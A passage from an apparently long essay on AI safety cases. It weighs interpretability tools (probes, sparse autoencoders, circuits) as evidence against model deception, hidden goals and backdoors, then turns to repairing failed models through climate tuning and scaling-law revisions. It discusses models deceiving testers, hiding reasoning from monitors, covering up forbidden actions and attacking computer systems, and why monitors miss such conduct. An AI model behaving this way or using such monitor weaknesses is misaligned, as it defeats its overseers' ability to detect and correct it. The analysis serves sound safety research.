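Ruling out an ability without a test is much harder to defend. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that two curves can fit small models almost equally well, yet their predictions of the computing power a larger model needs can differ by a factor of 75. Predicting ability from loss adds further uncertainty. Ruling out an ability is most plausible when the model is very far from having it. If a model fails at every part of a task, including the easy ones, and the next model will use the same data and methods with slightly more computing power, its developer has good reason to expect another failure, but the models that most need a safety case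 are seldom in that position.

Before there is a model to test, developers still have to decide whether to start a training run. A forecast can help them choose which safeguards to prepare and when to pause the run for testing. If the safety case includes the claim that the finished model lacks a dangerous ability, they should not rely on the case until that model has been tested.

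## Can a safety case rest on interpretability claims that fail some of their tests?

Tests of a finished model cover only the situations the testers thought of. A model could answer honestly in all of them, for instance because it suspected it was being tested, and still deceive people later. Some developers therefore want to look inside the model for the causes of its behaviour. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, hopes this would let developers find out what dangerous knowledge a model has. They might also be able to systematically block "jailbreaks", the tricks people use to get round a model's safeguards, instead of discovering them one at a time.

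### Tools for looking inside a network

A language model processes text in layers. For each token, each layer produces an activation, which is a list of several thousand numbers.

A probe is a simple classifier that works on these numbers. To build one for harmful requests, researchers run the model on requests that people have labelled harmful or harmless, record the activations and fit one weight to each number. The probe's score is then

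s = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b,

where the a's are the numbers in the activation, the w's are the weights and b is a constant. A high score means that the request is probably harmful. Researchers can build a probe only for something they already know to look for, and they need labelled examples of it.

A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation as a long list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from the list:

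a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern of activation, and each f is how strongly that pattern appears in the current text. Researchers train the autoencoder to copy its input accurately using few features. They then collect the texts in which a feature is strongest and label the feature, for example as "mentions of living rooms".

A circuit is a part of the network that researchers think carries out a particular task. An intervention is an experiment in which they change an activation, for example by setting one feature to zero, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

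| Tool | Safety claim it could support | A neighbouring prediction that people can check |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | No sign of deception was active while the model wrote this answer | The probe also works on new kinds of deceptive answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | An audit of the model's features would have found a hidden goal | Labels fit much worse when the network has learned nothing |
| Circuit | The model refuses dangerous requests for the reason the developer gives | No equally good explanation contradicts this one |
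| Intervention | Suppressing this pattern prevents deception | It also does so in a retrained copy of the model |

Researchers have checked several of these neighbouring predictions, and some have failed.

### Networks with nothing to find

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models in which they had replaced the trained weights with random numbers. Each autoencoder had 64 times as many features as there were numbers in the activation, with only 32 features active at a time.

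The researchers judged the features with a common automatic method. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, another language model wrote a label based on texts that activated the feature. It then read texts with some words marked and used the label to judge whether those words activated the feature. If good labels indicate learned concepts, the random networks should have scored much worse than the trained ones. But in the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped.

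The method can give low scores. When Heap and colleagues fed the trained model random noise in place of each word's usual numbers, the labels did little better than chance. Small random networks also scored fairly low. But a large random network still turns each word into its own consistent pattern, so an autoencoder can have a feature for the word "Tuesday". The label "Tuesday" will then be correct, although the network has learned nothing about days of the week.

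Heap and colleagues measured how many different tokens activated each feature. Most features in the random networks responded to one token or a few, while features in later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range, which suggests that they represent more abstract concepts. They conclude that a high average score is not enough to show that autoencoders find something real in trained models, but they don't rule out that autoencoders do.

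The score is not a severe test in Mayo's sense, because a network without any learned concepts would probably have passed it too. Developers who relied on such scores have lost that support, while those whose evidence came from interventions, or from successfully detecting something, have lost much less.

### New kinds of input

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders help detect unfamiliar kinds of harmful requests. They trained detectors on 4,046 requests, some of which they disguised with four jailbreaks. They tested the detectors on 3,850 requests from other collections, using two new jailbreaks. Both sets included harmless requests that look harmful, such as an instruction to simply repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

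An ordinary probe scored 0.999 on the new requests. The score is the chance that a detector ranks a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5. Detectors built from about 20 autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new requests. The team had expected them to do well because, if a few features correspond to the model's own concepts, a detector built from them should pick up harmful intent and ignore accidents of the training data.

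The autoencoders also lost information. When Smith's team trained a probe on the autoencoder's copies of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by 0.002 on familiar kinds of request and by 0.048 on the new ones. A developer who had tested only familiar requests would hardly have noticed the loss.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, reached a similar result on a much wider range of tasks. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline appeared on the front page, and tested whether adding autoencoders to a set of five ordinary methods would improve performance. For each task, they chose the method that did best on one set of data and then used it on another. The autoencoder method did best in 14 tasks, but adding it slightly lowered performance overall. It did not help on average when examples were scarce,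 when one answer was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks with altered inputs, including some in a different language, ordinary probes generally did better.

Autoencoders also helped find a flaw in the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmless from harmful requests was responding to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected the data, which probably helped the ordinary probes too. Kantamneni and colleagues got similar insights from simpler methods, so the autoencoder may not have been necessary.

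These failures count against the claim that an autoencoder's features are the concepts the model itself uses, but not against ordinary probes, which passed a hard test. However, Smith's team trained those probes on thousands of labelled harmful requests. A developer who wants to detect deception by a new model has no comparable dataset, because the deception that matters may not have happened yet.

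### Several explanations of one network

Even a perfect match between an explanation and a network's behaviour may not show that the explanation is right. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on small trained networks in which many incompatible explanations met the field's strict causal standards. Some researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what it calculates, while others start with a possible calculation and look for it in the network. Neither procedure gave a single answer. Many different circuits reproduced the behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations.

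For example, suppose a network has two inputs, A and B, and should answer yes if exactly one of them is on. It might check whether at least one is on and then rule out the case where both are. Or it might check for A without B, and separately for B without A. Both methods give the same answers for all four combinations of A and B. But a developer who monitors an internal signal meaning "both are on" is relying on the network using the first method, because the second has no such signal.

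Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers can use either explanation. But a deception monitor depends on an intermediate step, so the developer has to know that the model really takes that step. Large language models might leave more or less room for rival explanations than these tiny networks do.

Interventions can also mislead. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, found that researchers usually have to change many neurons, the network's basic units, before a model gets a fact wrong. If switching off a single neuron doesn't change the answer, that neuron may still have helped produce it.

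Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. An auditor who finds no feature for a hidden goal in one autoencoder might therefore have found one in another. The developer can reduce the risk of missing such a feature by training several autoencoders, but all of them may miss it.

### Finding a planted goal

The best-known success is an Anthropic experiment reported in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). Marks and colleagues trained a language model to please the automatic judges that score answers during training, including by exploiting the judges' faults. Four teams who did not know about this objective then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, did not.

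The successful teams used autoencoders, but they also questioned the model and searched its training data. Their success is good evidence that people with full access can uncover a hidden goal, but weaker evidence of how much the autoencoders helped. It also comes from only one model, with one goal that researchers had put there.

More recent work extends this success to other planted behaviours. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap compared models' neurons before and after the models were altered. The comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours, including backdoors, which only a particular trigger sets off. The method requires a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared.

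Developers also use evidence from inside their models in practice. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic writes that the company's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work that can improve safety within about 18 months. The team now helps investigate incidents in which models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on what the model was representing internally when it acted.

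Lindsey cites the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the developer's description of the model's abilities and risks, as a reason for urgency. According to the card, the model is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its written reasoning may therefore miss more. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is also harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

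This is a reason to want internal monitoring, but it isn't evidence that monitoring works. A monitor has to detect a problem before anyone knows about it, whereas investigators already know that something has gone wrong and can compare the internal explanation with records of what the model did.

Some of the successful methods are simple. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, draws on an Anthropic study of whether a Claude Sonnet model recognised evaluations, in which adding a simple pattern to the model's activations worked better than more complex methods. Nanda argues that researchers should judge interpretability methods by how well they perform on measurable, safety-related tasks instead of trying to understand the whole model.

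### If the theory behind a detector is wrong

Researchers turned to autoencoders because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the theory that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in overlapping patterns. An autoencoder was supposed to separate these concepts.

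In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped to find the original examples. In Cammarata's account, neurons usually start with one function and develop related ones. One neuron, for example, first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself".

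Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. Better tools and newer models explain part of the difference, but Cammarata acknowledges that the figure also depends on what counts as one job and how people treat weak activations.

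Shone and Dunlap reached a compatible result by studying what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron helps to produce the word "John" both for a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It has the same effect in both contexts, although the texts that activate it suggest a mix of computer crime and the Bible. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, also found that circuits traced through neurons can be as sparse as those traced through an autoencoder's features.

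A network can be hard to read even if its individual neurons are readable. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion to Cammarata's essay, found that one model predicted text almost as well with only the strongest 8% or so of the neurons in its selected components. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same standard to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, so an auditor of the largest model would have far more to read.

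Another critique, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), notes that people wanted interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unexpected situations. Successfully explaining neurons on ordinary text is related to that task but may be very different from it.

Even if Cammarata is right about superposition, that wouldn't stop a detector built from an autoencoder's feature from working. If the detector has correctly sorted thousands of fresh requests, it can still be adequate, by Parker's standard, for sorting similar ones. Ordinary probes don't depend on the theory of superposition at all, because they need only some weighted sum of the activations that separates the two kinds of case.

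But the developer loses a reason to trust the detector in situations where it hasn't been tested. The theory implied that a feature was one of the model's own concepts, so it should be active whenever the model used that concept, even in an untested situation. Baumberger and colleagues ask climate modellers to supply this kind of background knowledge. Without it, the developer has only the detector's track record, which doesn't cover the situations that a safety case about future deception depends on.

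A better theory doesn't necessarily produce a better detector. In the second part of their work, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute to the output, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

### Finding something and finding nothing

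The teams in the hidden-objective experiment did not need a correct theory of neurons, because even a feature with a misleading label could have prompted them to ask the model a revealing question, and the answer would have been evidence in its own right. But an auditor who finds nothing has no clue to follow up, so the conclusion that the model has no hidden goal depends entirely on whether the method would have found one if it were there.

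An example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and that an audit finds convincing signs of one in 60% of models that have it and, by mistake, in 1% of models that don't. Now suppose there is a 50% chance that the theory behind the audit is wrong in a way that makes this kind of goal invisible, so that the audit finds signs of it only by mistake.

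| | Theory right | Even chance that the theory is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a hidden goal before the audit | 10% | 10% |
| After the audit finds signs of one | 87% | 77% |
| After the audit finds nothing | 4.3% | 7.2% |

An auditor relying on a doubtful theory still has a strong reason to stop the release and look further if they find signs of a hidden goal. But they learn very little from finding nothing, because that lowers the chance of a hidden goal only from 10% to 7.2%.

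To lower the chance of a hidden goal from 10% to 0.1%, the audit would have to find more than 99% of hidden goals. To show that it can, auditors would have to find every one of about 300 planted goals, because an audit that finds 99% would miss at least one of them about 95% of the time. The planted goals would also have to resemble goals that might arise naturally. Present tools seem far from this standard. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9% of the true features in an artificial test where researchers knew what those features were.

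When deception is rare, even an accurate probe can flag far more honest answers than deceptive ones. Suppose a probe catches 99% of deceptive answers and raises a false alarm for one honest answer in a thousand. If 1,000 of a billion answers are deceptive, it will flag 990 of them, along with about a million honest ones. A developer would need a second check to tell them apart. The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to check, but it would miss about ten deceptive answers.

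Internal evidence can also expose a false claim that a model lacks certain knowledge. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Shone and Dunlap tested methods for doing this on knowledge useful for cyberattacks, and found that most appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A developer who only asked the model questions might have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

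### Nanda's argument and the replies

Nanda once believed that interpretability was a realistic way to make highly reliable safeguards for very advanced AI, and perhaps the only one. He withdrew this claim in 2025 in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. He had accepted the argument that a deceptive model can easily fake its answers, but that its internal processes would be much harder to fake. He now thinks this argument holds interpretability to a lower standard than tests of behaviour, which are widely considered unreliable.

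Nanda gives several reasons for doubt. Interpretability tools miss things, and nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to measure them against. A model also seems to contain many untidy rules for special cases alongside its orderly parts. An advanced model might learn to make its internal processes hard to read. Above all, he sees no good way to prove that deception is absent, because nobody knows whether that would require understanding 90% of the model or 99.99%. He would still use interpretability as one safeguard among several.

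One reader replied that 99.9% might be enough, because developers could build a system from only the part they understood, leaving out any deception hidden in the rest. Another reader agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for only about 20 to 50% of even the tiny parts of a model that researchers try to explain. Nanda added that an autoencoder's copy of an activation can carry information that its labels don't capture, such as the exact strength of each feature. The same worry applies to the error terms that researchers add to cover what an explanation leaves out.

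Another reply is that, if each generation of models helps to build the next, developers may need to know only whether deception is increasing or decreasing. A tool that missed half the cases could show this if it missed the same share in every generation, but a more capable model might hide a larger share of its deception.

Others pointed to the success of probes. One reader cited a reported accuracy of 95 to 99% for a detector by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes gave more than 99% confidence on new kinds of input in new generations of models, though he thought they might for a well-studied model in a well-studied area.

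A further comment gives the example of a model that confines people because it has concluded that this is good for them. A monitor that looks for hostile intentions would correctly find none, so a claim of absence has to cover more than hostile intentions.

Nanda's case is strong against a safety argument that relies on interpretability alone, but weaker against one that combines interpretability with other evidence. If behavioural tests miss 10% of deceptive models, an audit of the models' internals misses 20%, and their failures are independent, the two together miss only 2%. The failures will not be independent if the same people choose what to look for in both, or if a model good at hiding deception from one is also good at hiding it from the other. One reader argued that the audit may be especially valuable because companies train their models to sound friendly, which makes their answers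 a poor guide to what is happening inside.

### Proofs from incomplete explanations

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross and colleagues, describes a way to use an incomplete explanation without trusting the part it leaves out. The experiments aim to prove that the accuracy of a small single-layer network, trained to pick the largest of several numbers, is at least a certain value.

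One way to do this is to run the network on every possible input. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 17 million inputs, which a computer can manage, but the total grows far too quickly for this to work on a language model. Gross and colleagues instead used their understanding of how the network works to write shorter proofs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as turning an explanation into a program that calculates a worst-case bound on the network's performance. A more faithful explanation gives a higher guaranteed accuracy with the same amount of computing, or a similar guarantee with less computing.

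A poor explanation of a network leads to a weak guarantee, but not a false one, if researchers can limit how much the unexplained part affects the answer. Suppose the explained part always puts the right answer at least 3 points ahead of any other, and the unexplained part can never change that lead by more than 2 points. The network must then be right. If the unexplained part could change the lead by 4 points, the researchers could no longer guarantee a right answer, although the network might still give one every time.

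The physicists who studied whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere also relied on a bound, but they might have left out an unknown reaction. Here the researchers have all the network's weights, so they can limit what the unexplained part does without knowing why it does it. If a related prediction failed, such as a guess about what some component is for, the proof would guarantee a lower accuracy but would still be valid.

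Worst cases add up in such a proof. If ten unexplained parts can each change the lead by 1 point, the proof has to allow for a change of 10, even if the effects nearly always cancel. Gross and colleagues identify this build-up of unexplained errors as a main obstacle. They suggest that researchers might instead estimate the typical case. That would give more useful numbers for larger networks, but the result could be false if the researchers were wrong about what is typical. A proof about deception would also need a definition of deception exact enough for a program to check, which is much harder to write than a definition of the largest number.

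## Does repairing the model after a failure restore confidence?

The town's engineers can adjust their surge model, which predicted 2.0 metres in the river mouth, until it gives the 2.6 metres that the gauge recorded. If they narrow the funnel in the model, the water rises only in the river mouth, and the prediction at the wall protecting the hospital stays at 4.2 metres. If they instead increase the push of the wind by 30%, the water rises everywhere. The prediction at the wall becomes about 5.5 metres, and the model predicts that the hospital will flood.

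Both repaired models match the gauge reading exactly, but they give different answers to the one question the town needs answered. The reading can't show which model is right, because the engineers adjusted both models to fit it.

### How modellers tune a climate model

Climate modellers face this problem whenever they tune a model. On average, about 340 watts of sunlight reach each square metre at the top of the atmosphere, and the Earth reflects or radiates nearly all of it back to space. The oceans keep only about half a watt. A simulated planet that loses too much or too little energy will drift to an unrealistic temperature. In the poll by Hourdin and colleagues, 70% of modelling centres called this energy balance a decisive target.

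Modellers usually begin by running the atmosphere alone with observed sea temperatures, adjusting uncertain numbers until the energy flows nearly balance. Then they connect the ocean and check that the temperature is still realistic. Most of the numbers they adjust describe clouds, which cool the planet by about 20 watts per square metre. Because that figure is uncertain by several watts, modellers can remove an imbalance of one watt by adjusting the cloud settings, even if the imbalance has nothing to do with clouds. Winsberg and colleagues count such settings as pseudo-detail, because they correct the global total without reliably describing the clouds.

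Tuning can hide a fault in this way, and because errors can cancel, it can also make the fault harder to remove. But Hourdin and colleagues point out that tuning sometimes exposes a fault. If modelers have to set a number outside the range that measurements allow, the formula that uses it is probably wrong. For example, the American model GFDL-CM3 simulated too little twentieth-century warming. Researchers found they could correct this by letting cloud droplets turn to rain at a smaller size, but observations did not support a size that small.

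Modellers disagree about whether to aim for the observed warming. In the poll, 35% rated it very important or decisive, while 30% would not consider it during development. When an article alleged that modellers calibrate nearly every model precisely to the twentieth-century record, a climate modeller replied on RealClimate that the simulated warming ranged from 0.25 to 1.17 °C, far too wide a spread for precise tuning. This is a good answer to the claim of precise calibration, but it doesn't rule out looser tuning, such as leaving a parameter alone once the match is good.

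### Can the same data tune a model and support it?

Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that data used to tune a model can also count as evidence for it, which many climate scientists deny. They treat a model with adjustable numbers as a family of versions, each with its own values for those numbers. Tuning is then an ordinary test, in which the data make some versions more probable than others. The same data can also favour one family over another. To compare two families, a scientist averages how probable the versions in each family made the data, giving more weight to versions that were more plausible beforehand.

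Suppose families A and B each have four equally plausible versions. The versions in A give the observed data probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0, an average of 0.2. In B, one version gives 0.4 and the others give 0, an average of 0.1. After tuning, the best version of each family fits equally well, but the data still favour A by two to one.

Steele and Werndl find this reasoning in a 2002 study by Harvey and Kaufmann, which compared climate models that included only human influences with models that also included natural ones. Harvey and Kaufmann used past temperatures to narrow the plausible strength of aerosol cooling from as much as 3 watts per square metre to at most 1.5. All the best-performing versions included natural influences, so the same temperatures also supported the models with both kinds of influence. Scientists must not then count those temperatures again as new evidence,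 just as a detective who suspects a rich guest because of an expensive earring at the crime scene can't cite the earring as further proof.

The philosopher Mathias Frisch defends a weaker form of the scientists' rule. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a good fit achieved by tuning supports a model's other predictions of the same quantity less than an equally good fit without tuning. Success without tuning is a better sign that the model represents the important processes correctly. Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, adds that this can be difficult to detect in any other way. If scientists already know that the processes are right, the untuned fit loses its advantage.

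The two positions are compatible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of representing the processes correctly. Without tuning, a correct model would match past warming 60% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time, so a match raises the chance that the model is correct to 86%. If the modellers tune the model to match past warming, a correct model might succeed 99% of the time and an incorrect one 90%, so a match raises the chance only to 52%. The tuning data support the model, as Steele and Werndl say, but only slightly, as Frisch would expect. The engineers can adjust their funnel to give almost any reading, so their match with the gauge is even weaker evidence.

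Steele and Werndl also acknowledge that data may favour one known model family over another when both are wrong, a difficulty that matters more for a safety case. To know how much the data support a family overall, scientists would also need to know how probable the data would be if every known family were wrong, and they can seldom even estimate that.

### Lakatos's test for a repair

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos accepted that scientists may protect a good theory by changing the assumptions around it. Around 1970, he proposed that such a change deserves credit only if it leads to new predictions and some of them turn out to be true. He called a research programme "degenerating" if its supporters only adjust it to accommodate failures.

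A repair to a model can account for a known discrepancy and still be wrong. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier kept the theory, proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where that planet should be. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position in 1846. Le Verrier later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit the same way, by proposing a planet called Vulcan. Astronomers learned which repair was right only by searching for the planets. Nobody found Vulcan, and Einstein's theory eventually explained Mercury's orbit without it.

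A repair that only adds adjustable numbers can make a model's predictions worse. Suppose that in another bay the water really rises one metre for each unit of storm strength, and a gauge there is off by 0.1 metres each time. A straight line, which has two adjustable numbers, fits the gauge's four readings fairly well, and a cubic curve, which has four, fits them perfectly.

| Storm strength | Gauge reading | Straight line | Cubic curve |
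|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 m | 1.06 m | 1.1 m |
| 2 | 1.9 m | 2.02 m | 1.9 m |
| 3 | 3.1 m | 2.98 m | 3.1 m |
| 4 | 3.9 m | 3.94 m | 3.9 m |
| 6 | none yet (true surge 6.0 m) | 5.86 m | 1.1 m |

The cubic curve fits the gauge's small errors, and as a result it predicts that the worst storm will be harmless. Its perfect fit is not evidence for it, because a cubic can pass through any four such readings.

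Steele and Werndl (2016), in *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*, discuss cross-validation, which can catch this. Researchers leave out some of the data, fit the model to the rest and see how well it predicts what they left out. With the strongest storm left out, a straight line through the other three readings predicts 4.0 metres, close to the recorded 3.9. A curve that passes exactly through all three predicts 4.7. But the method assumes that the omitted data come from the same conditions as the rest, so a pass is weaker evidence about a storm stronger than any on record. Steele and Werndl also want scientists to weigh any gain in fit against a loss of physical plausibility. The cubic curve is also physically implausible, because it predicts that the water falls as storms get stronger.

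### Repairing the law for dividing computing power

In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues repaired an influential scaling law for AI models. With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded in 2020 that the best model size grows as computing power raised to the power 0.73. With 100 times the computing power, a developer should make the model about 29 times larger and use only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues put the exponent at about 0.5, so the model size and the amount of text should each grow about tenfold. They recommended roughly 20 tokens of text per model parameter.

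If Hoffmann's team was right, existing models were too large for the amount of text they had learned from. The team tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model. It outperformed larger models that had used similar computing power, so the repair passed Lakatos's test by correctly predicting something new.

Their explanation of Kaplan's error did less well. They suspected the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model's weights, because Kaplan's team had not adjusted the rate's decline to the length of each training run. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's original exponent of 0.88, which a correction had lowered to 0.73, and then changed one thing at a time.

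| Change to Kaplan's method | Exponent | Growth in model size for 10 times the computing power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 6.8 times |
| Count the computing cost of the last layer | 0.71 | 5.1 times |
| Also shorten the warm-up | 0.60 | 4.0 times |
| Also fit the learning rate's decline to each run | 0.57 | 3.7 times |
| Instead, keep the rate constant but tune the settings for each model size | 0.50 | 3.1 times |

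Kaplan's team had left out the computation in a model's last layer, which is a much larger share of the total in small models. The warm-up, during which the learning rate gradually rises, was so long that small models needed extra text to finish it. Each update also used too much text, so small models made too few updates. These mistakes affected larger models less, which skewed the trend. The cause Hoffmann suspected explained very little of the gap.

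In this reproduction, two errors also happened to cancel. The poor settings made the loss too high, while the missing layer made the amount of computation look too low. The relation between computation and loss therefore came out nearly right, although the recommended model size was wrong.

Porian's team then used the corrected law to choose the settings for a larger training run, and the run's loss matched the predicted trend. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, tested part of the diagnosis by simulating Hoffmann's study at small scale with Kaplan's way of counting parameters. They got exponents close to Kaplan's, and reproducing the error this way is good evidence that the counting method helped cause it.

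Hoffmann's own work also needed a repair. His team had estimated the best ratio in three ways, including by fitting the formula for loss. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 data points from a published graph and found that the fitted formula matched them badly. The formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter, not 20. Its stated uncertainty was so small that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs, and Hoffmann's team had probably made fewer than 500. Hoffmann's team confirmed that its fitting program had stopped too early.

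The corrected fit gave about 20 tokens per parameter, in agreement with the other two methods, so the recommendation still held. But the correction raised the formula's estimate of the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data from 1.69 to 1.82, so anyone who had used the old formula to forecast loss needed to recalculate.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, also found that the reported sizes of Hoffmann's models differ by up to 15% from the sizes a standard formula gives for their designs. The recommended ratio stays near 20 training tokens per parameter whichever sizes they use. They then distorted the sizes deliberately. Multiplying every size by the same factor changed the recommended ratio, but the ratio still did not vary with computing power. Adding the same number to every size made the ratio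 rise or fall as computing power grew, because a fixed amount matters more in a small model. Kaplan's omission had a similar effect.

After these checks, the revised advice deserves more trust than Kaplan's did before anyone had challenged it. But it concerns loss, and forecasts of particular abilities can still fail. The repair could also have overturned a safety case that relied on every model below a certain size being too weak to be dangerous, because Chinchilla outperformed larger models.

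### Adding bends to a scaling law

Some results don't follow a smooth scaling law at all. Ethan Caballero and colleagues proposed a more flexible formula in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022). With one bend, it is

y = a + bx^(−c) × (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−gf).

Here y is the error and x is the amount of computing power, data or parameters. The first part is an ordinary scaling law. The bend adds three numbers: d is where it occurs, g is how much steeper the curve becomes, and f is how gradual the change is. Each further bend adds three more numbers.

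Caballero and colleagues reported that their formula extrapolated more accurately than its rivals on a large collection of image and language tasks. This is a real success because they tested it on data they hadn't used for fitting. But extrapolation can fail when a bend lies far beyond the data. Suppose a developer has results for x up to 100, and the true curve has a bend at 10,000, with f = 0.5 and g = 1. Within the data, the bend changes the part of the error above a by at most 0.005%, which no experiment would detect. At x = 1,000,000, the bend makes that part 100 times smaller.

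A forecaster can therefore add a bend to the formula only after larger models have revealed it. Epoch AI's index bends in April 2024, when the rate of progress nearly doubled, and nobody could have located that bend by fitting earlier scores. Hoffmann's formula, which has no bends, is still the most widely used for loss. A formula with bends can describe a sudden rise in an ability after it happens, but a safety case needs warning of the rise beforehand.

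### An error term that makes any explanation exact

Researchers made a different kind of repair to sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's copy of an activation is never perfect, and errors build up when researchers put the copy back into the network. When they trace circuits, they therefore often add an error term, e:

a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + e.

Because e is whatever the features leave out, the equation is always exact, even if the researchers chose the features at random. Including e lets them study the features without damaging the network and measure how much of the behaviour depends on the unexplained part. The term hides a failure only if someone presents the exact match as evidence that the explanation is right.

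In *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Joshua Engels, Logan Riggs and Max Tegmark found that a simple linear formula could predict about half of the unexplained part, e, from the original activation, so e is not just noise. Larger autoencoders mostly did poorly on the same texts as smaller ones, so building a bigger one may not help with those texts. The unexplained part can also matter for safety. The Google DeepMind team's probe trained on an autoencoder's copies, which omit e, was worse at recognising new kinds of harmful request than its probe trained on the originals.

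Some researchers now trace circuits through neurons instead. Neuron activations come directly from the network, so this method needs no error term until someone simplifies the circuit by dropping the weaker neurons. In their proofs, Gross and colleagues treat the leftover part more strictly by calculating the most it could change the answer. An auditor who can't calculate such a limit can at least set the error term e to zero and report how much of the behaviour disappears.

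### When a repair restores trust

Adjusting the model achieves little by itself, as the numbers from the earlier river-mouth example show. In that example, the engineers were already unsure of the funnel.

| What the engineers know or have done | Chance that the safety conclusion is false |
|---|---|
| Before the gauge reading | 4.9% |
| After the failed prediction | 9% |
| They narrow the funnel in the model until it gives 2.6 metres | 9% |
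| A survey shows that the funnel's shape was wrong | 4.9% |
| The repaired model also predicts a new reading on the open coast | 2.3% |

Narrowing the funnel doesn't restore confidence in the model, because the engineers could have done it whether or not the model was right about the wind. The survey helps because it provides independent evidence of what caused the failure. Porian's experiments provided the same kind of evidence for Kaplan's law, and a bend in a capability trend becomes more credible once someone can identify the new training method that caused it. Adding an error term doesn't identify an independent cause, because researchers define the term by the failure itself.

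The new reading helps only if the engineers write down their prediction first and a model with the wrong wind would probably fail to predict the reading. The 2.3% figure was calculated by assuming that such a model would fail 70% of the time. If both conditions hold and the prediction is correct, the safety conclusion is better supported than it was before the failure, because the model has passed a new test.

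The engineers also have to recalculate the surge at the wall, whatever they repair. The survey might show that the model had the funnel's shape right, and they might then trace the error to the wind, confirm it with buoy measurements and correct it. If the new model predicted the next several storms well, they would have good reason to trust it more than the old one. But it would put the great storm's surge at about 5.5 metres, half a metre above the top of the wall.

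## How should a safety case treat a model with known failures?

While the town's engineers wait for the survey of the river mouth, someone may ask whether the hospital's safety case still holds. The engineers need a way to record an unresolved doubt.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

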